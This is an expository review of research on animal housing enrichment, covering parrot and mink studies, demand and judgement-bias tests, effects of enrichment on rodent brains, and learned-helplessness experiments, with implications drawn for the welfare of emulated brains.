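Good early housing might protect an animal that later moves somewhere worse, or it might make the loss harder to bear. Latham and Mason (2010) asked in the title of a paper whether a taste of enrichment is worse than none at all. Cussen and Mench (2015) later followed parrots through such a loss and reported the results in *The Relationship between Personality Dimensions and Resiliency to Environmental Stress*.

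Their 13 parrots had grown up with enrichment. Each lived alone in a cage about 90 cm wide and 120 cm high, but could see and hear the others. It had a grapevine perch with bark to strip, a softwood cube to chew and a dish of water for soaking food. For about two hours a day it also had hanging feeders or toys. Six days a week a person spent 15 minutes with the bird, gave it treats and let it fly round the room.

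Cussen and Mench then removed nearly all of this for 20 weeks. They took away the vine, the toys and the visits, and replaced the softwood cube with a hardwood one that the birds could not easily chew. They also told the cleaning staff not to talk to the parrots. They then restored everything for another 20 weeks. At the end of each stage, they filmed every bird for 12 hours and measured how much of its active time it spent on stereotypies.

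The parrots' stereotypy rose when their enrichment was removed and fell when it was returned, but it stayed significantly above the original level. Their average feather score, out of eight, went from 7.3 to 6.7 and then to 7.0. Lack of interest in the enrichment cannot explain why their stereotypies persisted, since they spent about 40% of their active time using it both before they lost it and after they got it back. Stereotypy increased less in parrots that observers had earlier rated as more extraverted.

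An important weakness of the experiment is that no birds kept their enrichment throughout. The parrots were young and became more active at each stage, so they might have developed some stereotypy with age anyway. Cussen and Mench also measured the birds only once per stage, at the end, so the stereotypy could still have been declining after 20 weeks.

The experiment also did not include parrots that had never had enrichment, so it cannot answer Latham and Mason's question. Cussen and Mench's birds got worse, but they may still have done better than birds raised in bare cages. The results for mice that repeatedly lost access to a playpen are more troubling, because these mice performed more stereotypy than mice that never had one. Withholding enrichment on this evidence would be rash, but anyone who provides it should plan to keep providing it. In a virtual environment, a software update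 or an attempt to save on computing costs might remove it.

### Illness and early death

Cait and colleagues looked for physical harm from conventional cages rather than for stereotypies, which enrichment might reduce merely by giving animals something else to do. They combined 214 studies, with 6,495 mice and rats in total, that compared conventional cages with enriched ones. They excluded studies in which only the conventionally caged animals lived alone, so that loneliness could not account for any difference.

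In most of the studies, researchers induced the disease, so the results show how severe an illness became, not how often animals fell ill. To compare the studies, Cait and colleagues used the standardised mean difference, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Animals in conventional cages did worse on all five conditions: cancer (0.71), cardiovascular disease (0.72), stroke (0.87), signs of anxiety (0.91) and signs of depression (1.24).

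Animals in conventional cages were also about 48% more likely to die at any given time than animals in enriched cages, and their median survival was about 9% shorter. The increase in risk was similar when researchers had not given the animals a disease.

Cait and colleagues attribute the harm to chronic stress, but exercise could be part of the explanation. They sorted 160 disease comparisons by what the enriched cage added. In 142 of them it added a running wheel, and in 78 of those the wheel was the only addition that counted. They found no significant difference between wheels and other additions, but only 18 comparisons involved no wheel, too few to settle the matter.

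The underlying studies have the usual faults. Only about 35% reported that the people measuring the results did not know which cage an animal came from. More than half of those with group-housed animals counted each animal as a separate case, although the experimenters had enriched whole cages. Cait and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the disease results: nine fairly small studies reported enormous benefits, and no similar set of small studies reported the opposite. The effect remained substantial after they corrected for this. Failing to hide the treatment from observers typically inflates such results by 0.19 at most, much less than the differences they found.

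A more basic difficulty is that "enriched" has no fixed meaning. Two-thirds of the studies did not adequately describe the conventional cage. Ratuski and Weary, who compared 29 reviews of rodent enrichment, point out that a mouse with nesting material counts as enriched in some studies and unenriched in others. One supplier marketed a plastic mouse box as enriched because it had an indented corner.

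An average across such studies supports giving animals more than a barren cage, but gives little guidance on what to add. Cait and colleagues could not identify which additions helped most. If a housing standard required only "enrichment", a laboratory could claim to meet it with the indented box.

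## How researchers measure what an animal needs from its surroundings

Researchers can test which additions to a cage matter most to an animal by letting it choose between them, or by making it work for what it chooses. A newer kind of test is meant to detect the animal's mood instead.

### Preference tests

In a preference test, the researcher gives an animal access to two or more options and records which it uses. Waiblinger and Konig, for example, gave gerbils a dark burrow and a transparent one side by side. The results show only how the animal ranks the options. A mouse that prefers a wire floor to bare plastic may still dislike both, and even an animal that chooses consistently may hardly care which option it gets.

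The time an animal spends with something is also a poor guide to its importance. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews research on water baths for farmed mink. In two of the studies, mink with free access to a bath were in or around it in only 1.4% of observations. The bath could still be important to them, since animals also spend little of the day drinking and cannot do without it.

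An animal's choice also depends on its past experience, its current state and what it can see. In one study, mink often sat beside the water for long periods before going in. In another, hand-reared mink never became good swimmers unless people had introduced them to water early, so an adult that avoids a pool may not know how to use it. Mink also use water baths more around feeding time, so a test just before a meal could give a different answer from one a few hours later. In an experiment by Warburton and Mason, mink were less motivated to reach toys when they couldn't see the toys from where they made the choice.

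### Demand tests

A demand test measures how much effort an animal will pay for access to a resource. The animal has to push open a weighted door, say, or press a lever a set number of times, and the researcher raises this price in steps. The idea comes from economics. When prices rise, people go on buying bread or rice but cut back on luxuries. Economists measure the difference as the elasticity of demand:

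$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\text{percentage change in amount taken}}{\text{percentage change in price}}$$

Suppose an animal must push a 0.50 kg door to reach either food or toys, and the researcher then increases the weight to 0.60 kg, a rise of 20%. The results might look like this:

| Resource | Weekly visits at 0.50 kg | Weekly visits at 0.60 kg | Change in visits | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
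| Food | 50 | 48 | −4% | −0.2 |
| Toys | 50 | 35 | −30% | −1.5 |

The two resources look equally important at the lower weight, but the results at the higher weight show that food is a necessity and toys are a luxury. Demand is called inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, which means that the animal's total effort rises as each visit takes more effort. Here the total weight it pushes for food rises from 25 kg to 28.8 kg a week, while the total for toys falls from 25 kg to 21 kg. When researchers test more than two levels of effort, they usually plot the logarithm of visits against the logarithm of effort per visit and take the slope of the line as the elasticity.

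The same data give other measures of value. The reservation price is the most work the animal ever does for one unit of the resource. Consumer surplus, the area under the demand curve, measures how much more work the animal would have done than it had to.

All these measures can mislead if the animal can get the resource elsewhere without working for it. A mouse that receives nesting material in its home cage every evening has little reason to work for it in the afternoon. Researchers therefore often use a "closed economy", in which the animal lives in the apparatus and can get the resource only by working for it. Counting visits can also mislead. When Cooper and Mason made the door to a pool heavier, mink visited less often but swam more on each visit, so the fall in visits would exaggerate the decline in their interest in swimming.

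### What farmed mink will pay for

The best-known demand test concerns farmed mink. A typical fur-farm cage is about 90 cm long, 40 cm wide and 30 cm high, and contains a nest-box, drinking water and a paste-like food. Wild mink patrol territories 1–4 km long, use several nests and hunt on land and in water. Opponents of fur farming said that the cages frustrated the animals. Defenders replied that the mink were healthy and bred well, so they must have adapted to captivity.

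Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, approached the dispute by measuring what mink would pay for. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the set-up. Eight male and eight female adults, all raised on farms, each lived alone in a standard cage with doors to seven extra compartments. These held:

- a pool 1.5 m long and 0.5 m wide, with water 20 cm deep
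- a raised platform at the top of a 2 m vertical wire tunnel
- novel objects, such as packaging and traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily
- a second nest-site, made from a wire box of hay
- toys to chew and handle, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing, to show how much the mink valued extra space by itself

The researchers weighted the doors at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 kg for a week each and recorded every visit automatically. The pool ranked first on all four of their measures, with the most inelastic demand, the highest reservation price, the largest consumer surplus and the greatest total expenditure. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than the hay, which came second.

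Next, Mason and colleagues blocked 14 mink from one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, but it did not rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. The researchers concluded that farm cages frustrate mink, particularly by preventing them from swimming, even after more than seventy generations of captive breeding.

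They also called the response to losing the pool "indistinguishable" from the response to losing food, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The average rise in cortisol was about 50% larger without food than without the pool, and a study of 14 animals could easily miss a real difference. Cortisol also helps the body release energy, and the mink that became most active when the pool was closed tended to show the largest rise. Some of the rise may therefore reflect exertion, although frantic activity at a closed door could itself be a sign of frustration.

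Vinke and colleagues are more sceptical about swimming. Fur-trade associations helped fund the research behind their review, but one of its co-authors, Cooper, was also one of the three researchers on the 2001 study. Vinke's group suggests that closing a familiar door might upset a mink whatever is behind it. The mink showed no response to losing the hay or the empty compartment, which counts against this, though losing a place they value less may simply matter less to them. The group also points out that mink like to drink from the bath, so those shut out of it may have drunk less, which can raise cortisol. However, thirst cannot fully explain why mink work to reach the pool, because in an earlier experiment they still worked to swim when they could drink from a bowl without working for it.

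Later findings conflict on whether losing a bath stresses mink. One group found that cortisol stayed raised for up to two weeks afterwards. Warburton and Mason found that mink scrabbled to get back in but showed no significant rise in cortisol. Most studies also found similar levels of stereotypy in mink with and without a bath, and in one study 14 of 40 mink never entered the water.

Vinke and colleagues conclude that swimming is probably not an innate need. They think mink want to swim only after they have tried it, so a mink that has never had a bath would not miss one. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Many of the stereotypy studies were small, and most used adults, whose habits may have formed before they had a bath. Young mink with a bath also played more, so they may benefit from one even if they would not miss it.

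The pool's first place also depends on what else the researchers offered, and none of the seven compartments had a running wheel. In later lever-pressing experiments by Hansen and Jensen, demand for a wheel was about as inelastic as demand for swimming water. Mink with free access to one worked no less hard for the other, so they seem to want the two for different reasons, and a farmer could not replace the pool with a wheel.

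### Judging mood from an ambiguous cue

A demand test measures how much an animal wants a particular thing, but not how it generally feels in its housing. Anxious or depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events negatively. In *Cognitive bias and affective state*, Harding, Paul and Mendl (2004) looked for the same tendency in rats.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave the lever alone when they heard another, to avoid a burst of unpleasant noise. Half the rats then lived in unpredictable housing. Afterwards, the researchers played tones pitched between the first two. Pressing the lever suggests that a rat expects food, and holding back suggests that it expects noise. The rats from unpredictable housing gave more "pessimistic" responses. "Pessimistic" describes only their behaviour, and the test does not show that they consciously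 felt gloomy.

This judgement-bias test is based on the idea that mood may be a running estimate of how well things are going. An animal that has recently had bad experiences has some reason to expect another when a cue is unclear. But a rat may also leave a lever alone because it isn't hungry or didn't notice the tone. Many later versions therefore require a different action for each cue, such as pressing a left or a right lever.

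*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically, but the standardised difference was small, at 0.20. This means a typical animal from the better conditions would be more optimistic than about 58% of those from the worse ones, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect was about 0.43 when animals had to choose between two actions and 0.15 when they could do nothing instead. It rose to about 0.6 when the analysis used only the cue with the largest effect in the expected direction from each comparison, but choosing the best result in this way inflates the figure.

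Lagisz and colleagues consider the test valid, and drug studies provide some support for this. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, found that drugs that alter mood also shift animals' responses to ambiguous cues. But a valid test can still be too insensitive to compare two cages. By the usual calculation, an experiment would need nearly 400 animals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20.

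Studies of housing disagree, which is unsurprising given such a small average effect. In *The influence of regularly changing enrichment on the cognitive judgement bias*, Groneberg, Hoppe and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which rats, starlings and pigs became more optimistic with enrichment, and others in which grizzly bears and pigs did not. In *Development of an IntelliCage-based cognitive bias test for mice*, mice even seemed more optimistic after researchers removed their enrichment and restrained them.

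Siewert, Bierbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of enrichment removal on cognitive judgement bias of mice*, tried two versions of the test. In one, mice learned to use the position of a bar on a touchscreen to work out which side to touch for a large or small serving of condensed milk. In the other, they learned to use the length of a tunnel to work out which hole to choose. The researchers then took the nesting material, cardboard house and chewing stick away from half the mice, but left them a plastic tunnel for welfare reasons. They found no effect in either version or in a separate test of anxiety. Only 24 mice started training on each task, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest change in mood. The mice may also not have minded the loss much.

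A more basic problem is that researchers can check the test only if they already know which animals are worse off. *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity* (Parker, Paul and colleagues, 2014) again compared unpredictable housing with ordinary housing, but this time the rats in ordinary housing were more pessimistic. They also seemed more anxious in two other tests. Because the three tests agreed, the judgement-bias test may have worked and the researchers may have been wrong about which housing was worse. For a rat in a dull cage, some disruption could be better than none. If so, the 2004 result is harder to explain.

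### When animals choose badly

The main objection to relying on animals' choices is that animals may not choose what is good for them. Rats will work for cocaine, for instance. An animal may also undervalue something whose benefits come much later. Vinke and colleagues give the example of play, which young rats need in order to cope with social stress as adults, but which has a low priority in the short term. A young rat that has to work for both food and a playmate might therefore work too little for the playmate.

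An animal may also not know what it is missing. A mink that has never swum cannot show how much it would value swimming, and an emulation copied from a caged animal's brain would have the same gaps in its experience. Researchers can partly address this by letting animals explore a resource before testing how hard they will work to reach it. But this may create a desire that the animal did not have before, and Vinke and colleagues criticise the mink studies for this reason.

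An animal's choices are best treated as one kind of evidence and checked against its health and behaviour. Both kinds of evidence support giving gerbils a dark burrow, because they choose it and those that grow up with one rarely develop stereotypic digging. The case for giving mink a pool is less complete. Mink work hard to reach a pool and young mink play more when they have one, but researchers have found no effect on breeding or immune responses, and the evidence on stress and stereotypy is mixed. A housing standard could reasonably require the burrow, but the case for requiring the pool depends more on how much weight one gives to what the animal wants.

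## What rich and poor housing do to the brain

Measuring brain anatomy avoids two problems with preference tests and behavioural observation. An animal may choose badly in a preference test, and an observer counting its somersaults can usually see what kind of cage it lives in. An animal cannot choose how thick its cortex is, and a technician can measure a numbered slice of brain without knowing where the animal lived. Researchers have shown repeatedly since the 1960s that housing changes the brain's structure, but it has been harder to work out which changes matter to the animal.

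### From Hebb's pets to the weight of the cortex

In the 1940s the psychologist Donald Hebb let his children keep laboratory rats as pets. The rats explored the house for some weeks. Back in the laboratory, they solved problems better than rats that had never left. According to *Psychobiology of plasticity* (Rosenzweig and Bennett, 1996), the pets kept or even widened their lead over a series of tests, and Hebb concluded that rich early experience had made them permanently better at learning. But a house differs from a cage in so many ways that nobody could tell which differences had helped.

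Mark Rosenzweig and Edward Bennett worked at Berkeley with the psychologist David Krech and the anatomist Marian Diamond. At first they wanted to know whether brain chemistry explains why some rats are better at mazes. They measured acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down one of the brain's chemical messengers, and found that it was more active in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, of rats that had worked on harder problems. Training seemed to change the brain. Because training rats takes a long time, the group decided to house them in different kinds of cages and let them learn without training.

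They assigned littermates of the same sex at random to different kinds of housing, most often these:

- enriched: 10–12 rats in a large cage, with objects that the researchers changed daily
- standard: three rats in an ordinary laboratory cage
- isolated: one rat alone in a cage of the ordinary size

Bennett, Diamond and Krech (1964) reported in *Chemical and anatomical plasticity of brain* that enriched rats developed a heavier, thicker cortex than their restricted littermates. Other scientists were incredulous, and Hebb warned the group that such an important claim needed especially careful tests.

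In *Effects of Environmental Enrichment and Impoverishment on Rat Cerebral Cortex* (1972), Diamond, Rosenzweig and colleagues describe what those tests involved. The anatomists received each brain under a code number, projected thin slices at about 22 times life size, traced the outlines and measured the depth of the cortex with a ruler. In one set of experiments, 50 pairs of littermates lived in enriched or isolated housing from 60 to 90 days of age. The enriched rats had a thicker cortex in every segment of the occipital region, a largely visual area at the back of the brain. In older rats housed in these conditions for 80 days, the difference was only 4–5%, and only in part of that region. A rat's cortex is less than 2 mm thick, so this is under a tenth of a millimetre. Still, the group compared the weight of the cortex in 21 experiments between 1966 and 1969 and found a difference every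 time.

Rats that changed housing at 285 days of age also showed the effect, so it did not depend on exposure in early life. Two hours a day in the enriched cage, for a month or more, had similar effects to living there. Four days were enough to change the weight of the cortex, but the differences in thickness were larger after 30 days than after 80.

### Dendrites, synapses and new neurons

A thicker cortex might contain more connections, or only bigger cells and more blood vessels. William Greenough and his colleagues at the University of Illinois examined individual neurons using the Golgi stain, which colours a small fraction of the cells completely and leaves the rest clear. This let them measure a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its input. Many dendrites carry spines, tiny knobs that usually hold one synapse each.

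Rosenzweig and Bennett put the increase in the extent and branching of dendrites at 25% or more, with a parallel increase in synapses per neuron. In another experiment, a given length of dendrite had 10% more spines. These changes are much bigger than the few per cent increase in cortical thickness.

Greenough also helped to show that learning causes some of this growth. He and Chang trained rats on a visual task with one eye covered, and the dendrites branched more in the half of the visual cortex that mainly serves the open eye. Both halves of a rat's brain share the same food, hormones and exercise, so general health or fitness cannot explain the difference.

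In 1997 Gerd Kempermann, Georg Kuhn and Fred Gage found that enrichment can also increase the number of neurons. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, keeps producing neurons in adult rodents, but many of them soon die. Kempermann's group injected mice with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, so they could find the new cells later. More of the new neurons survived in mice that lived in a large cage with tunnels, toys and a running wheel. These mice had 15% more neurons in the layer of the hippocampus that the new neurons join than littermates in standard cages.

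That experiment compared two cages. In 2013 Julia Freund, Kempermann and colleagues asked how much animals differ within a single one. They put 40 genetically identical female mice in one large, complex enclosure for three months and tracked them with implanted tags and a set of antennas. For each mouse they calculated its roaming entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its time across the enclosure:

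$$RE = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of antennas and $p_i$ is the share of time the mouse spent near antenna $i$. With 20 antennas, a mouse that never left one spot would score 0, one that split its time equally between two spots would score 0.23, and one that spent equal time at all 20 would score 1.

The mice became less alike as they grew older, even though they shared both their genes and their enclosure. Those that roamed more had more new hippocampal neurons, but this is only a correlation, and mice that roam more probably also get more exercise. Providing a rich environment evidently doesn't guarantee that every animal benefits equally.

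Researchers still dispute whether adult humans grow new hippocampal neurons. In 2018 Shawn Sorrells and colleagues found no young neurons in the adult tissue they examined, and within weeks Maura Boldrini and colleagues reported thousands of them in people as old as 79. Both groups stained tissue from dead or surgical patients, and such stains work less well when preservation is delayed too long. In 2025 Ionut Dumitru and colleagues instead measured gene activity in single cell nuclei, and found dividing precursor cells in the hippocampus of some adults and hardly any in others. This makes it more likely that some adults produce new neurons, but we don't yet know how many or whether their surroundings affect the number. Someone planning to emulate a human brain therefore cannot assume that the emulation needs this part of the mouse's biology.

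### Jumping deer mice

The rat experiments were about learning more than welfare. Mark Lewis and his group at the University of Florida have linked brain anatomy to stereotypy in deer mice, small North American rodents that often jump on the spot or turn backward somersaults in standard cages. *Animal models of restricted repetitive behavior in autism* (Lewis, Tanimura and colleagues, 2006) describes three experiments in which the group raised deer mice in enriched or standard cages for 60 days after weaning, then measured their stereotypies.

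The enriched mice performed much less stereotypy on average. But some of them still jumped a lot, and some mice in standard cages hardly jumped at all, so the researchers could compare four groups. They measured an enzyme that reflects how active neurons have been over a long period, the density of dendritic spines, and the level of BDNF, a protein that helps neurons survive and grow. In the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that helps to start and stop actions, all three measures gave the same pattern:

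| Housing | Stereotypy | Activity, spines and BDNF in the striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched | Low | Higher |
| Enriched | High | Lower |
| Standard | Low | Lower |
| Standard | High | Lower |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that enrichment changed the brain only in the mice whose behaviour benefited. This may be slightly too strong, because the original report on the spines, *Environmental enrichment* (2003), also mentions that dendrites branched more after enrichment and does not limit this to mice without stereotypies.

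The table shows that calm mice in standard cages differed from calm mice in enriched ones, so reduced activity or spines in the striatum from barren housing cannot be enough on its own to make mice jump. Perhaps a well-developed striatum protects a mouse from stereotypy, and a mouse without this protection may or may not develop one. Or some mice may use the ladders and tunnels more, which would exercise their brains and leave less time for jumping. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers sorted the mice by the behaviour they developed.

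There is more direct evidence about the circuit. The striatum sends signals along a direct pathway, which releases a chosen movement from inhibition, and an indirect pathway, which helps to maintain inhibition. Among deer mice kept in standard cages, those that jumped more had less enkephalin, a chemical found in the indirect pathway's neurons (r = −0.40, or about 16% of the variation in stereotypy). Tanimura, Vaziri and Lewis (2010), in *Indirect basal ganglia pathway mediation of repetitive behavior*, then found that the subthalamic nucleus, a relay on the indirect pathway, was less active in highly stereotypic mice, and that enrichment returned its activity to normal. Drugs that stimulate the pathway also reduced the jumping.

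Highly stereotypic deer mice were also slower to adjust when a reward moved from one arm of a T-shaped maze to the other. This fits the fault in switching that Garner and Mason inferred from the behaviour of bank voles, and the deer-mouse work suggests a plausible location for that fault in the brain.

It is less clear that enrichment reduces stereotypy through the same changes in other animals. Farmer, Febo and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental enrichment reduces restricted repetitive behavior by altering gray matter microstructure*, scanned C58 mice, an inbred strain that jumps a lot. The scans measured how water moves through brain tissue, which depends on how the cells are arranged. Three weeks of enrichment changed the readings in much of the young mice's grey matter. But after six weeks, housing had no overall effect on any scan measure, even though enriched females jumped far less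 than females in standard cages. The brain changes may have been temporary while the benefit lasted, or the scans may have been too crude to show what remained. Only 16 young mice had usable scans, so even the early effect needs replicating. Another 2024 paper by Farmer, Febo and colleagues, *Environmental Enrichment Attenuates Repetitive Behavior and Alters the Functional Connectivity*, still describes the mechanisms as largely unknown.

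Enrichment does not always reduce repetitive behaviour. Mice without a working copy of *Shank3*, a gene that synapses need, groom themselves repetitively, and *Environmental enrichment has minimal effects on behavior* reports that enriched rearing did not change this. The groups had only 6–11 mice each, so the study could have missed a small effect. But better housing may be unable to compensate for faulty synapses, and it could also fail to help an emulation with a serious error in its synapses.

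### Enrichment or deprivation

A difference between enriched and isolated rats could mean that enrichment builds up the brain or that isolation holds it back. To find out, the Berkeley group compared both groups with rats in standard cages. *Rat brain* (Bennett, Rosenzweig and Diamond, 1969) reported that the enriched rats had a heavier cortex than both the standard and the isolated rats, so isolation was not the whole explanation. Diamond and colleagues found signs of both effects, with enrichment mostly affecting the upper part of the cortex and isolation mostly affecting the sides.

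Lahvis (2017) argues in *Unbridle biomedical research from the laboratory cage* that all these experiments compare deprived animals with slightly less deprived ones, because the standard cage is not a neutral starting point. In his view, the word "enrichment" makes the standard cage sound normal, when it is a tiny fraction of an animal's natural range and never changes in response to anything the animal does. Even the enriched cages lack weather, danger and food that comes and goes. He cites a study in which the visual cortex of caged rats differed greatly from that of free-living rats, although many generations of captive breeding could explain some of the difference.

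Lahvis is probably right that the standard cage is the abnormal condition. For a housing standard, though, it matters more to know when further improvements stop helping, whether we call them enrichment or relief from deprivation. The Berkeley experiments cannot show this because they compared only three levels of housing, all much poorer than a wild rat's environment.

The damage from isolation was less permanent than Hebb's work with pet rats had suggested. When the Berkeley group gave rats a series of trials in each of three kinds of test, the isolated rats tended to catch up with the enriched ones. A few weeks of maze training also made up for the cortical weight that rats had lost over 300 days of isolation. Similarly, the hippocampus of food-storing birds stays small if they have no chance to hide and recover food, but it still grows if they get that chance later than usual.

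### Running, company and things to do

The enriched cages at Berkeley provided company, space, objects and exercise all at once. Bennett and colleagues reported that neither handling nor extra movement explained most of the effect on the cortex. In another experiment, Bennett, Rosenzweig and colleagues made rats cross a maze to get from their food to their water. After 30 days of this without company, the rats' cortex had become heavier, so a problem to solve was enough by itself to produce an effect.

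Exercise seems to matter most for producing new neurons in the hippocampus. In 1999 Henriette van Praag, Kempermann and Gage found that a running wheel alone increased their number about as much as a fully enriched cage did. In 2012 Martina Mustroph and colleagues tested toys without a wheel and found no increase.

A third result comes from *Environmental and behavioral modulation of the number of substantia nigra dopamine neurons*, which compared male mice in standard cages, in cages with a wheel, and in cages with a wheel and other enrichment. It counted dopamine-producing cells in the substantia nigra, the midbrain region that supplies the striatum with dopamine. The wheel alone produced a small increase that could have been due to chance. Mice with the full enrichment had about 850 more of these cells than mice in standard cages, or 17%. The researchers identified the cells by staining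 for an enzyme used to make dopamine, so the increase may reflect existing cells that started making the enzyme rather than new cells.

A designer who wanted only to maximise new hippocampal neurons would put a wheel in the virtual environment and leave out nearly everything else, while one who wanted only to increase the weight of the cortex would build a maze and might leave the animal alone in it. Neither measure is good evidence of whether the animal needs company, yet company prevented stereotypy altogether in parrots.

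### Whether a thicker cortex means better welfare

Brain growth alone is poor evidence of good welfare, because stressful treatment can also cause it. The Berkeley group attributed their results to learning, and animals learn from bad experiences as well as good ones. In a 2002 study, Ajai Vyas and colleagues immobilised rats for two hours a day over ten days. Neurons in the rats' amygdala, a region involved in fear, grew longer and more branched dendrites.

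Stress hormones are a more direct measure of how an animal is coping, and most findings favour enrichment. *Environmental enrichment for laboratory rats and mice* describes an experiment in which researchers restrained male rats and measured corticosterone, the rodent equivalent of cortisol. Corticosterone levels reached about 400 ng/ml in rats from plain cages and about 300 ng/ml in rats from enriched ones, and returned to normal sooner in the enriched rats.

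The results are less consistent in females. Chronically stressed female rats had about 15% more corticosterone in enriched cages than in plain ones. In another experiment, enrichment made male mice less anxious but females of the same strain more anxious. New objects can be stressful, and the females may have been more sensitive to them. An enriched cage might therefore promote growth in an animal's brain while also making it more anxious.

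The deer-mouse results are better evidence about welfare than the rats' thicker cortex, because the same mice that had more spines also behaved better. Even so, the brain measures add little to what one could learn about the mice's welfare by watching them. They are more useful for explaining why enrichment works, which is what engineers need to know for an emulation.

### An emulation with fixed connections

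How much of this applies to an emulation depends on how its engineers build it and whose brain they copy. In the simplest models, including Eon's fly, the strength $w_{ij}$ of each connection stays the same whether the animal spends a year in an empty box or in a simulated garden. Such a model cannot grow a thicker cortex, lose spines or develop a habit.

Surroundings could still matter to an emulation without plasticity. A very detailed emulated gerbil, for example, might badly want a dark burrow, since that urge could arise from the current activity of its neurons without any lasting change in their connections. But months without a burrow would do it no cumulative harm, and enrichment could not make it more resilient. The demand tests and burrow experiments would still be relevant to such an emulation, but most of the brain research would not.

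### An emulation that can change

If the emulation has working plasticity, its surroundings can shape it, but only in ways that its rules allow. Hebb proposed the best-known rule, that a connection becomes stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. A simple version is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, x_i x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activity of the two neurons, $\Delta w_{ij}$ is the change in the connection between them, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. By itself this rule is unstable. A stronger connection makes the two neurons more active together, which strengthens it further. Real brains also weaken connections and keep overall activity within limits, and an emulation without these processes might do worse in a stimulating environment than in a dull one.

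Even a stable version only adjusts connections that already exist. The rats in enriched cages also grew dendrites and synapses, and the mice kept more of their new neurons. An emulation that lacked rules for growth might learn its way round a complex virtual environment without any of these changes. It is hard to say how much of enrichment's benefit to behaviour such an emulation would miss, because nobody knows how much of that benefit depends on growth.

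Engineers could test the rules by repeating the Berkeley experiment with two copies of an emulated rat. They would run one copy in a rich virtual environment and the other in a barren one for 30 simulated days, then check whether the two brains had come to differ as real rats' brains do. The copies would be more closely matched than any pair of littermates. However, the test deliberately keeps one copy in bad conditions, which is a problem if the emulation can suffer. Comparing a standard environment with an enriched one would be kinder than using isolation, but the difference between the brains would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

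Freund's identical mice became different from one another in a shared enclosure. Identical emulations with working plasticity probably would too, as soon as they had slightly different experiences. An inspector who found one copy doing well could not assume that a thousand others were too.

### An emulation of an animal from a cage

A scan could copy an animal's habits and also subtler effects of its housing. If engineers set connection strengths by counting synapses, as in the fly model, an emulation of an isolated rat with fewer synapses per neuron would start with weaker connections. A scan of a deer mouse with a stereotypy might also copy the imbalance between its direct and indirect pathways.

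The animal's age at the time of the scan might affect whether good virtual surroundings could reverse such effects. *Spontaneous stereotypy and environmental enrichment in deermice* (2006) reports that enrichment from 24 to 84 days of age greatly reduced stereotypy, and that the mice still performed less of it than controls after moving to standard cages. Enrichment was equally effective when it began at 84 days, but not in mice aged 11–14 months. The Berkeley rats were more adaptable, since their cortex still responded at over nine months, but this does not show that an established habit would have disappeared.

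If the emulation has fixed connections, nothing in its virtual environment could reverse the effects of poor housing. The safest course is to give the animal good housing before scanning it, preferably from birth, and to record how it lived. Tunnels and nesting material cost almost nothing compared with mapping a whole brain.

The same advice may apply to insects. Martin Heisenberg and colleagues reported in 1995 that the size of a fruit fly's mushroom bodies, which it needs for learning about smells, depends partly on its living conditions. The flies used for the current brain maps came from laboratories, so their wiring may already differ from that of wild flies.

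## Control over the environment and learned helplessness

A running wheel turns only when the mouse runs, and a puzzle feeder releases food only when the parrot works at it. Enrichment like this gives an animal both more to do and more control, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Controllability is the degree to which an animal's actions affect what happens to it. To test its effect, researchers have to expose two animals to the same events and let only one of them influence those events. The best-known experiments of this kind used dogs and electric shocks.

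### Dogs that could or could not stop a shock

In the 1960s, two students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs exposed to unavoidable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could easily have escaped (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023, *From helplessness to controllability*). The test used a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. An inexperienced dog runs about frantically until it scrambles over the barrier, which ends the shock. Within a few trials, it crosses quickly. Many of the previously shocked dogs instead ran about for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped by itself.

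Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, asked whether the earlier shocks had caused this, or the dogs' inability to stop them. They divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped the dogs in the escape and yoked groups into a hammock and gave them 64 shocks to the hind feet. A dog in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel beside its head. In the yoked group the panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average for that trial. The normal group had no shocks in the hammock. A day later, every dog had ten trials in the shuttle box:

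| Group | Average time to cross | Average failures out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.3 | 6 of 8 |
| Normal | 25.9 seconds | 2.3 | 1 of 8 |

The yoked dogs were yoked controls, subjects that receive the same events as another subject but cannot influence them. Both shocked groups received the same number of shocks, at the same strength and for the same total time. If pain alone made dogs passive, the escape group should have done badly too, but it did about as well as the dogs with no earlier shocks. The groups were small, but if control made no difference, the chance that all six failing dogs among these 16 would come from the yoked group is about 1 in 290.

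The comparison has weaknesses. Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group because they never learned to press the panel, which might have removed poor learners from that group alone. They later tested one of the two in the shuttle box, and it escaped normally. A dog that ends its own shocks also knows when they will end, so the design does not fully separate control from predictability.

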